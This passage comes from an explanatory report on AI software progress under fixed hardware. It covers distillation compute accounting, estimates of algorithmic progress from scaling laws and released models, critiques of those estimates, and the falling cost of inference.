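Spending on data is weak evidence either way, because companies also spend heavily on researchers and experiments. One critic estimates that AI progress would be less than 25 per cent slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on examples from human experts. That estimate doesn't cover research into data, such as better filters.

Karpathy's program nanochat trains a model to GPT-2's level on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this roughly 600-fold reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for tuning to the hardware and 8 for better data. The last three would together give a 100-fold reduction on an unchanged machine, though the tuning may depend on features that an older chip lacks. These factors are guesses,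 chosen to check whether the total is plausible.

The discussion under that post shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data from those of algorithms in released models. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reaches the same score on HellaSwag as two later model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with roughly a tenth of their compute. A commenter presented this as a gain from better methods. The post's author replied that Gopher also had access to about 20 times as much text from books, so the data could explain the result equally well. Another commenter objected to counting synthetic data as data, because producing it takes an algorithm.

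### How a small model learns from a large one

Researchers call the larger model in distillation the teacher and the smaller one the student. An early example is DistilBERT, which Sanh, Debut and colleagues made from Google's BERT in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019). BERT learns by guessing words left out of a text.

Sanh and colleagues built a student with half as many layers as its teacher, BERT, and copied every second layer from BERT instead of starting from random numbers. They then gave both models the same text with missing words. For the last word of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful…", BERT gives the highest probabilities to "day" and "life", but also gives some to "future", "story" and "world". The student can learn from these probabilities which other words would have been reasonable, whereas in ordinary training it would learn only from the word the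 writer used.

The student learns by reducing the quantity

loss = −Σ tᵢ · log sᵢ

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and sᵢ the student's. During training, both models calculate their probabilities from raw scores z with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature raises the probabilities of less likely words. For two words with scores of 4 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent, and a temperature of 2 gives 82 and 18 per cent. Sanh and colleagues combined this loss with the ordinary one and a third that aligns the two models' internal states.

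DistilBERT has 66 million parameters instead of BERT's 110 million and took 410 seconds for a test that took BERT 668. Its average score on a collection of language tests was 77.0, or 97 per cent of BERT's 79.5. Some scores fell further, such as from 69.3 to 59.9 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When the team started DistilBERT with random parameters instead of BERT's, its average dropped by 3.69 points, more than the 2.96 points it lost when trained without BERT's output probabilities. Much of DistilBERT's ability thus comes from parameters that BERT had already learned.

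Epoch AI has said that DistilBERT needed only 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT, but Sanh and colleagues do not report that comparison. They trained DistilBERT for about 90 hours on eight V100s, or 720 chip-hours, and compare this with RoBERTa, a later model that took a day on 1,024 V100s. DistilBERT used 2.9 per cent as many chip-hours as RoBERTa, which may be the source of Epoch's figure. A machine with eight chips from 2017 could train DistilBERT in about four days, provided that BERT had already been trained.

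### Reasoning models and the work behind them

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, estimated the compute used to produce a distilled version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. Its teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a model with 685 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They assumed 800,000 examples totalling 600 million tokens. The times below are for a single H100 running at 38 per cent of its top speed, as in their calculation.

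| Work | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Student learns from the teacher's examples | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 21 hours |
| Teacher writes the examples | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 25 days |
| Student's original training on 36 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 144 years |

Wani and colleagues at Lenovo add up the first two rows and conclude that distillation is over 2,000 times as efficient as training an ordinary model of this size. But their total leaves out the third row, which the distilled model also needs because it starts from a Qwen3 that has already been through this training. It also leaves out the teacher's own training. Their estimate for the second row is too high, however, because the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a mixture-of-experts model. For such teachers, *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts only the parameters active for each token.

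Wani and colleagues also compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version scored 50.4 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, up from 10 per cent for the original. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 49 per cent, up from 30.4 per cent and slightly above a Llama model almost nine times its size. Distillation added only about 0.1 per cent to the compute used in the original training, but the distilled model needs more computation for each answer because it learns to write out its reasoning.

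Distillation can also replace some of the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. *The Qwen3 technical report*, as summarised in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives 1,800 GPU-hours for distillation and 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 74.4 per cent on AIME 2024, and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 67.6 per cent. A teacher model can provide feedback on every token, whereas a reward depends only on whether the whole attempt succeeded. Here too, the hours can't include the training of a large teacher, which takes far longer.

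### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation is worthwhile. In simplified form, their count of the compute is

C = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number used to train the teacher. The first term covers the student's training, the second covers the teacher's predictions for the student's text, and the third covers the teacher's training.

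If all three terms count and the teacher trains only one student, ordinary training always produces the better model for the same compute. Distillation produces the better model if the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student. Beyond that budget, ordinary training catches up. Distillation therefore helps most on an old machine when its owner can do only a short training run.

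Busbridge and colleagues found that a better teacher model produces a better student model up to a point, after which the student gets worse because it can no longer imitate the teacher. Some students also outperformed a weak teacher.

One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that distillation brings a single jump when developers first adopt it. The author replied that a better teacher should still produce a better student of the same size, say 50 billion parameters. If so, the owner of an old machine would benefit each time somebody else trains a stronger model on newer chips. The results of Busbridge and colleagues suggest that there are limits to how much a small student can gain from better teachers, though better distillation methods might raise those limits.

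### Where the teacher runs

Even if the teacher is already trained, the old hardware may have to run it during distillation. In *PowerOPD* (2026), the student generates text and the teacher scores it. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student, each round takes about 255 trillion FLOP for the teacher's scoring and 92 trillion for the student's training. The teacher thus accounts for nearly three quarters of this total, which excludes the operations the student uses to generate the text.

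If the training text is fixed in advance, a newer machine can run the teacher model before the old machine starts training. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. If only the teacher's text is stored, the old machine must still calculate the teacher's probabilities if the method needs them. Storing the probabilities too removes that work, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, 600 million tokens of text would need 120 terabytes, unless the owner keeps only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Training on the text alone, as with the DeepSeek-R1 examples, avoids both problems because it doesn't use the teacher's probabilities.

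A fair comparison of training methods includes the teacher's predictions in the total compute. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) does this by training the ordinary models on 1.42 to 1.44 times as many tokens as the models with a teacher, to make up for the teacher's predictions and the method's other extra computation.

Whether the teacher's training counts depends on the question being answered. Someone with an old machine today can download a student and a teacher's examples, and should count only the computation the machine still has to do. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the first row of the table gives that amount. But if the question is what the machine could have achieved by itself with better methods, all three terms of the formula count, along with any earlier training of the student. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 1.4 terabytes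 at two bytes per parameter, so many older machines could not run such a teacher, let alone train it.

The answer differs again for the world's existing chips as a whole. Even if nobody made more, companies could train a large teacher on some of the chips and distil it into students for the rest. The teacher's training would use compute from the same chips, so the total must include it once, however many students share it. If training the teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP and 1,000 students shared it, each student's share would be 10²² FLOP.

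Epoch AI points out that researchers estimating software progress usually count only the compute that went into the small model and omit the compute that went into the larger teacher model. The teacher's contribution then appears as a gain in efficiency, which makes software progress look faster than it is.

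## Statistical estimates from released models

Companies and universities have released hundreds of AI models since 2012, and researchers can use these to estimate software progress without training any models. For each model they need a release date, an estimate of the training compute and a measure of ability. They work out how much of the improvement over the years is left after accounting for growth in compute. This approach covers the large models that people use, which are too expensive for most experiments to reproduce. But nobody chose the models for a fair comparison, and newer ones usually have better software, better data and more compute all at once.

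### A scaling law with a term for time

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and eight colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They took the Chinchilla scaling law and let both parts of the loss above the floor shrink a little every year:

loss = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the time in years since a reference date. The constants a and b describe how fast the loss falls over time when N and D are fixed. To convert them into compute savings, the team treated each year of progress as an increase in model size and training text. Effective model size then doubles every (α/a) · ln 2 years, and the effective amount of text every (β/b) · ln 2 years. Because training compute grows with the product of N and D, these two growth rates add up to the growth rate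 of effective compute. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The team collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had all the necessary information for 231 models, including how well each one predicts Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They kept at most three models from each paper so that a few papers with many similar models would not dominate the results. They tried around 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of a model left out of the fit.

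The preferred formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The NeurIPS conference version of the paper gives halving times of 6.1 months for the preferred formula and 7.5 months for all the formulas pooled. The pooled interval runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, or from over 100× a year down to 1.4×, and the team is sceptical of the fast end.

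Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000× gain that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain with their experiments. The 2024 team warned that no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000×. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. The team attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language models to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40 per cent to better algorithms, the only part that somebody with a fixed machine would have received.

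Two members of the team, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, had developed the method in a 2022 study of image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that they found the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. Hernandez and Brown had measured a halving time of 16 months when they retrained networks to match AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu credit algorithms with 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement, more compute with 30 to 55 per cent and more data with 10 to 30 per cent.

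The formula for language models assumes that a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor for every size of training run. The team also tried versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, and these predicted models left out of the fit almost as well, so their data can't show whether gains depend on scale. When they added a separate term for Transformers, they assumed it lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size. Under that assumption, using a Transformer is equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to actual training runs give a factor of over 1,000 at a much smaller size. Epoch AI's summary of *Algorithmic progress in language models* accordingly warns against using the fitted rate to predict what models with small compute budgets can do.

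### A line through the most efficient models

The other method, which doesn't use a scaling law, starts with a chosen level of ability. A researcher finds the first model that reached that level, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted to these models' compute over time shows how fast the required compute falls.

Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages a model's results on several benchmarks. For each level of the index, he drew a line showing how the compute required to reach it changed over time. The median line falls by a factor of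 16 a year, so the required compute halves every 2.9 months. An average weighted by Scher's judgement gives about 60× a year, or a halving every two months. After considering other evidence, he expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, yet it scores higher when it reasons before answering. A tenfold reduction in compute over that time works out to a rate a little slower than 60× a year.

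In their Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues drew similar lines on their own capability scale. Their estimates range from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They have little confidence in the method, because a line through a few models can depend on when those models happened to be released. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models would show a gain of 5¹², or 244 million times, per year. Epoch AI notes that one of Scher's lines shows a gain of 30,000× a year.

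### Capability at a fixed training budget

Both methods mainly measure how much less compute an old result needs. The owner of an old machine would rather know how much better a model the whole machine can train. Ho and colleagues estimated this too, with a formula that relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b represents the quality of the software, including the training data. Fitting k to models from different years would attribute some of the gain from better software to compute. Ho and colleagues therefore used families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. They used four models each from Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and the average k was 0.168. With this value they calculated b for the models that had advanced the frontier of capability, excluding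 distilled models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year.

A developer whose training budget never changed would therefore have gained about 0.3 units of capability a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. At that rate, the 1.05-unit step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years. OpenAI took just under two and a half years, but it did not hold compute fixed. Under the formula that relates capability to task length, a gain of 0.3 units corresponds to tasks three times as long, with a range of 1.4 to 6.3 times. The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year, so slightly more than half of its progress would have been possible without more training compute.

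To convert the yearly gain into a saving, Ho and colleagues divided it by k. The central estimate is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. This step adds much of the uncertainty, as their results for the three families show:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in capability at fixed compute | Yearly fall in compute at fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2 to 10×) |
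| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1 to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7 to 50×) |

The three central estimates of the saving differ by a factor of five, while those of the rise at fixed compute differ by a factor of only 1.5. Other ways of fitting the data show the same pattern. Ho and colleagues found a yearly rise of 0.21 units and a saving of 2.7× when they estimated k from all models with known compute, and a rise of 0.37 units and a saving of 20× when they fitted compute and release date together. The rise at fixed compute, which matters more for an old machine, therefore depends less on the choice of method, although its error ranges are still wide.

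Ho and colleagues also compared models at equal compute directly, without using k. For a given training budget, they took models that had used at most √2 times more or less compute. They started with one that was at the frontier when it came out and drew a line through the later models that set a new record for this budget. They did this for 19 budgets, which fall into four groups:

| Training compute in FLOP | Budgets | Models per budget | Yearly rise in capability | Median |
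|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10²³ to 8.9 × 10²³ | 7 | 6 to 7 | 0.1 to 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 4 to 10 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 5 to 9 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The median of all 19 results is 0.4 units a year, close to the main estimate of 0.3. Neighbouring budgets overlap and share many of the same models, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent. The two largest budgets have the highest median, although the fastest single result, 1.6 units a year, comes from the smallest budget. The largest budgets have only three models each, so they are weak evidence that gains grow with scale. Ho and colleagues say they don't have enough data to test this.

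Epoch AI made a simpler estimate by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. To express the difference as compute, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rise with training compute among OpenAI's models without reasoning training. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, so the older methods would have needed about 30 to 3,000 times GPT-3's compute to match gpt-oss-20b.

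This estimate could be too low, because OpenAI's later models had better software as well as more compute. A curve through models from different years therefore overstates the benefit of compute and makes the older methods look better than they were. Other differences push the estimate up. MMLU appeared a few months after GPT-3, so only developers of later models could prepare for it. The newer model also reasons before it answers, which takes more inference compute, and it may have learned from the outputs of larger models, whose training compute isn't counted in its own.

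### Which compute the estimates count

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker made another estimate in a 2025 paper on how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. Epoch AI lists their result as about 3× a year. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed these studies in Epoch AI's newsletter and gave his own best guess of about 10×, which he said might change from one day to the next. The intervals in the table cover different probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable.

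| Estimate | Training compute counted | Yearly fall in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law with time, first version | Initial training | 2.7× | 1.8 to 6.3× (95%) |
| Scaling law with time, conference version, all formulas | Initial training | 3× | 1.4 to 130× (95%) |
| Capability scale, main method | Final training run, without distilled models | 6× | 1 to 50× (range over three families) |
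| Scher's lines | Mostly initial training | 16 to 60× | 2 to 200× (80%, around his overall guess of 20×) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly initial training | 3× | 2 to 40× (95%) |
| Ho's judgement in 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2 to 50× (80%) |

These figures exclude the compute that companies use for experiments and failed runs before the final training run. They also measure compute in operations, so they leave out gains from using a chip's arithmetic units more fully.

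Ho finds one implication of his estimate of 10× a year hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He suspects that better data explains much of the gap, and that a few inventions whose benefits grow with scale explain much of the rest.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

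Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing result falls. It doesn't measure how fast the best result would improve if the largest training runs stayed the same size.

Catching up can be faster because a follower knows that the result is possible, may know how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the first model's outputs. The first model to reach a level may also be inefficient, because its developer used a lot of compute to make up for mediocre methods. A critic of Scher's estimate named xAI's Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 as examples, but these two models don't explain most of the result. When Scher left both out, his weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year, and the median stayed at 16×.

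If software multiplied the value of compute by 60 every year at the frontier, a k of 0.168 would imply a rise of 0.69 units a year on the capability scale from software alone. The frontier actually rose by 0.55 units a year, with the help of rapidly growing compute. Even the lower k from Llama 3.1 would give 0.49 units from software, leaving almost nothing for the extra compute to explain. A yearly gain of 60× is therefore hardly plausible for a leading developer on unchanged hardware, though it may describe how quickly followers caught up in those years.

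Catch-up rates can also be too low for methods that help large runs more than small ones, as the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers showed.

### Missing compute figures and training for the test

Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it or leave the model out. Errors in these estimates are especially harmful when a researcher looks for the most efficient model at each capability level, because a model whose recorded compute is much too low will look like a breakthrough. Scher at first got rates of around 200× a year, then traced them to wrong compute figures for a couple of models.

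Post-training causes a similar problem because it raises a model's benchmark scores, but companies publish little about how much compute it takes. Most estimates therefore include some of the improvement in scores but little of the compute used to get it. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as initial training for the great majority of the models he used. If so, leaving it out hardly affects the estimates for those models, though Grok 4 is an exception.

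Compute figures for distilled models leave out the compute used to train the larger models they learned from. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify from their main analysis, but developers often don't disclose distillation. Even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models lowered the estimate only from 6× to 5× a year. Scher kept distilled models in because a follower can normally use existing models. That makes sense for a question about catching up, but it counts outside help if the question is what a machine could achieve alone.

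Developers can also train a model for particular benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing 9 benchmarks on which leading companies had reported results with 10 on which they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first set, about two fifths of a year's gain at fixed compute. Differences this large also appeared fairly often when the team divided the benchmarks at random, so the result is not statistically significant. It is weak evidence that targeted training explains only a small part of the progress. The test would not detect training that raises scores on benchmarks in general without helping as much in practical work.

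### Laboratories with different methods

The scaling law with a time term also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, doubts this because it would mean that universities in 2025 had algorithms as good as Anthropic's. Differences in methods would only add noise if they were unrelated to how much compute or data a laboratory uses, but laboratories choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work in smaller ones.

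To show the effect, Whitfill reduced the scaling law to the part that depends on data:

ln loss = ln B − β · ln D − b · t − β · ε

The last term, ε, is the amount by which a laboratory's methods are better or worse than the trend for that year. Researchers can't observe it, so the fit attributes its effect to whatever varies with it. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, the fit overestimates how useful data is and attributes less of the improvement to the passage of time. The estimated rate of progress, b/β, is then too low. If laboratories with good methods use less data, the estimate is too high.

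Whitfill thinks the correlation between companies' data and algorithms could be positive or negative. A company that is good at collecting data may also be good at algorithms, but one with much better algorithms may already be ahead of its rivals and have little reason to pay for more data. He ran simulations using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true growth rate of 45 per cent a year. The fit estimated annual growth at 16.5 per cent when the correlation was 0.5 and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, and he warns against taking them too literally.

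He also offers tentative evidence that the published rate is too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm the same give a β of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is b divided by β, correcting β alone would cut the growth rate to about a ninth, reducing a threefold gain each year to about 13 per cent. Ho concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that this could be a devastating objection to his paper.

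The factor of nine is much less certain than the general problem. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument and says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One possible reason is the floor E, which the preferred formulas in *Algorithmic progress in language models* leave out and the experimental scaling laws include. As a model approaches the floor, more data lowers its total loss by ever smaller percentages, so a formula without a floor needs a small exponent to fit the same results. The 2024 team found that adding a floor made little difference to the rate of progress. At least part of the gap between the exponents may therefore not be evidence of bias.

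The capability scale avoids some of this problem because Ho and colleagues estimated k from models that one company had trained with the same methods. Their direct comparison at equal compute can still suffer from it. If the first model at a given compute budget comes from a weak laboratory and the next from a strong one, the difference between the laboratories looks like progress over time. Whitfill's preferred remedy is an experiment that randomly assigns compute or algorithms.

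### One rate for different kinds of progress

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to expressing software progress as a single exponential rate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that three similar estimates describe different things and that their agreement is a coincidence. Epoch AI says that the training compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses that efficiency improves fourfold a year, which means the compute needed halves every six months. Another study estimates that the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds a year, halving every seven and a half months.

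Byrnes, drawing on Gundlach and colleagues, considers Epoch AI's figure mostly an artefact of growing compute, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens as models get larger, even if nobody improves the algorithms. Amodei's figure of fourfold progress a year would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, which Byrnes finds absurd. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, such as engineering work that only keeps a larger set of chips as busy as before. He attributes the third estimate, which is about inference, mainly to distillation.

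He himself estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He counts better data, longer texts and tuning for particular hardware separately. He does not think efficiency is a useful measure of some changes, such as training with human feedback or giving models tools.

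Readers disputed several of these points. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not covered in their ablation experiments. A member of that team replied that most of the techniques came after mid-2023, when the periods covered by its study and Epoch AI's both end. Byrnes first estimated the gain since 2018 at 3 to 5 times, then raised the estimate to 10 times after the comments. Another reader pointed out that Amodei had described only the current rate of progress, which may have been lower before. Byrnes would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when more easy improvements were left to find. A third reader argued that training with human feedback and training in reasoning count as efficiency gains, because they let a much smaller model match a larger one trained without them.

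In the reply most relevant to fixed hardware, a reader argued that Epoch AI's method should in principle find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The data include many models from after 2018 with different amounts of compute, although compute and time rise together so closely that the results are very noisy. In its review, Epoch AI agrees with Byrnes that the older estimates count gains from scaling up a few old inventions as gains from new ones. This objection doesn't apply to a direct comparison at equal compute, such as the one between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, because neither model has the advantage of a larger training run.

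In his answer, Byrnes agreed that later models are far better than earlier ones with the same compute. He said that algorithms and data both contribute, and that the controversy is over how much each does. The split also matters to someone with an old machine, who can copy a published algorithm but may not have access to the private training data that companies commission from experts.

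## Models in use: post-training, running costs and the limits of older chips

Most machines run models that someone else trained. The machines' owners benefit from methods that improve a finished model, newer models that do more at the same size, and software that gets more answers out of the same chip. How much each helps depends on the chip's memory and connections as well as its speed in FLOP/s.

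### Improving a finished model

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed published ways of improving a model after its main training run. They expressed each gain as the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the same kind of model to reach the new score without the technique. A larger factor means that the technique gets more capability from the same training compute.

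The table gives some of their estimates, with the extra training as a share of the original training compute.

| Improvement | Gain | Extra training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26× on one set of language tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50× |
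| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9× on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| A program in which copies of the model divide up a task and learn from mistakes | over 10× on a programming test | none | about 80× |
| Writing 100 solutions and having a second model choose one | over 26× on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Training on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

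Most of the gains in the review exceed 5×, and many exceed 20×. Many of the figures are lower bounds, because they come from a small improved model that beat a larger ordinary one. Toolformer, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters and beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion and took about 20 times as much compute to train. The extra training usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original run, so any machine that could train the model could also do the extra training.

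These gains are much narrower than those from more training compute. Giving a model a calculator improves its arithmetic but not its translation, while a larger training run improves almost everything. InstructGPT is the extreme case, with a very large gain on one kind of test and none on many others. Some of the techniques only work on models above a certain size. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they don't know how large the total gain is when a developer combines several improvements.

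The estimates are now mostly of historical interest because developers have built many of these techniques into their standard products. Someone who runs a current model already benefits from them.

### Better answers, but fewer of them

Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

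Epoch AI finds a similar break in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Training compute grew over the same period, so the index can't show how much reasoning alone would add on the same hardware.

Longer answers take more computation. At the rates in the table, a machine that can give 20,000 direct answers a day can give 2,000 if the model thinks step by step, and only 100 if the model writes 100 solutions to each problem and a second model chooses among them. Someone with a single hard problem would gladly use the slowest method, but a company that serves millions of people from the same chips could offer it to only a few of them. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks in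 many steps. It forecasts that access to the best models will become more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller ones, which may soon be as good as today's best.

### The falling price of a fixed score

Prices are another way to estimate how much computation an answer takes. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied the cost of running models on the benchmarks GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME (mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (programming tasks).

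They took token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website and used the cheapest provider for each model. Multiplying the prices by the number of tokens a model used gave the cost of the whole test. Prices per token alone would be misleading, because a reasoning model may charge little for each token but write many more of them. They then fitted the formula

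ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ · t

where t is the time in years. The constant β₂ gives the rate at which the cost changes for a given score. In the main analysis, they left out every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Part of that came from competition, as providers accepted lower profits, and part from cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so providers can't charge much more than the running cost. The team then divided out the fall in hardware costs, which it took to be 30 per cent a year.

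| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 90 per cent interval for the last row | 1.5 to 6.8× | 1.4 to 7.9× |

Too few open-weight models had results on SWE-bench Verified to repeat the calculation there. The remaining gain of about 3× a year covers better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and everything else except hardware and competition. If this estimate is right, the number of questions an unchanged machine could answer at the same score would roughly triple each year.

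The result depends heavily on which models are included. If the sample covers all open-weight models, even those that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the last step gives 1.9× a year on AIME and 0.85× on GPQA Diamond. The second figure would mean that costs rose. Gundlach and colleagues defend the narrower sample by arguing that a buyer who cares about cost would choose from it, and that developers of the other models may have aimed at something else, such as speed.

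The allowance for hardware matters less. Epoch AI (2026) later estimated that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, and using that figure leaves 3.1× on both benchmarks. A larger problem is that performance per dollar may be a poor measure of how much newer chips help with running models.

Progress also varies with task difficulty. The cost of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year before any adjustment, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. But the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles.

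*The Price of Progress* also estimates how much scores improve when the cost per question stays the same. It fits the trend in scores twice, once ignoring cost and once holding it constant. The table starts from a score of 50 per cent and shows the expected score a year later under each trend.

| Benchmark | Score after a year at any cost | Score after a year at constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 79% | 66% |
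| AIME | 93% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 71% |

Higher spending on each question was associated with about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond but little of the progress on AIME. On AIME, a model with a $0.10 budget matched what a model with a $1.00 budget had achieved about three months earlier. The SWE-bench trends rest on only 13 price points and are very uncertain.

A constant cost still buys more hardware each year as chips get cheaper. For GPQA Diamond, the fitted trend is

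ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.68 · t + 0.57 · ln(cost)

If hardware costs fall by 30 per cent a year, ln(cost) for the same amount of hardware falls by 0.36. The yearly gain on unchanged hardware is then 0.68 − 0.57 × 0.36, or about 0.48, which would take a model from 50 to 62 per cent instead of 66. This rough figure still includes any fall in prices due to competition, but it is one of the few estimates of how much answers improve when the hardware and the computation per question stay the same.

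### Newer models on the same card

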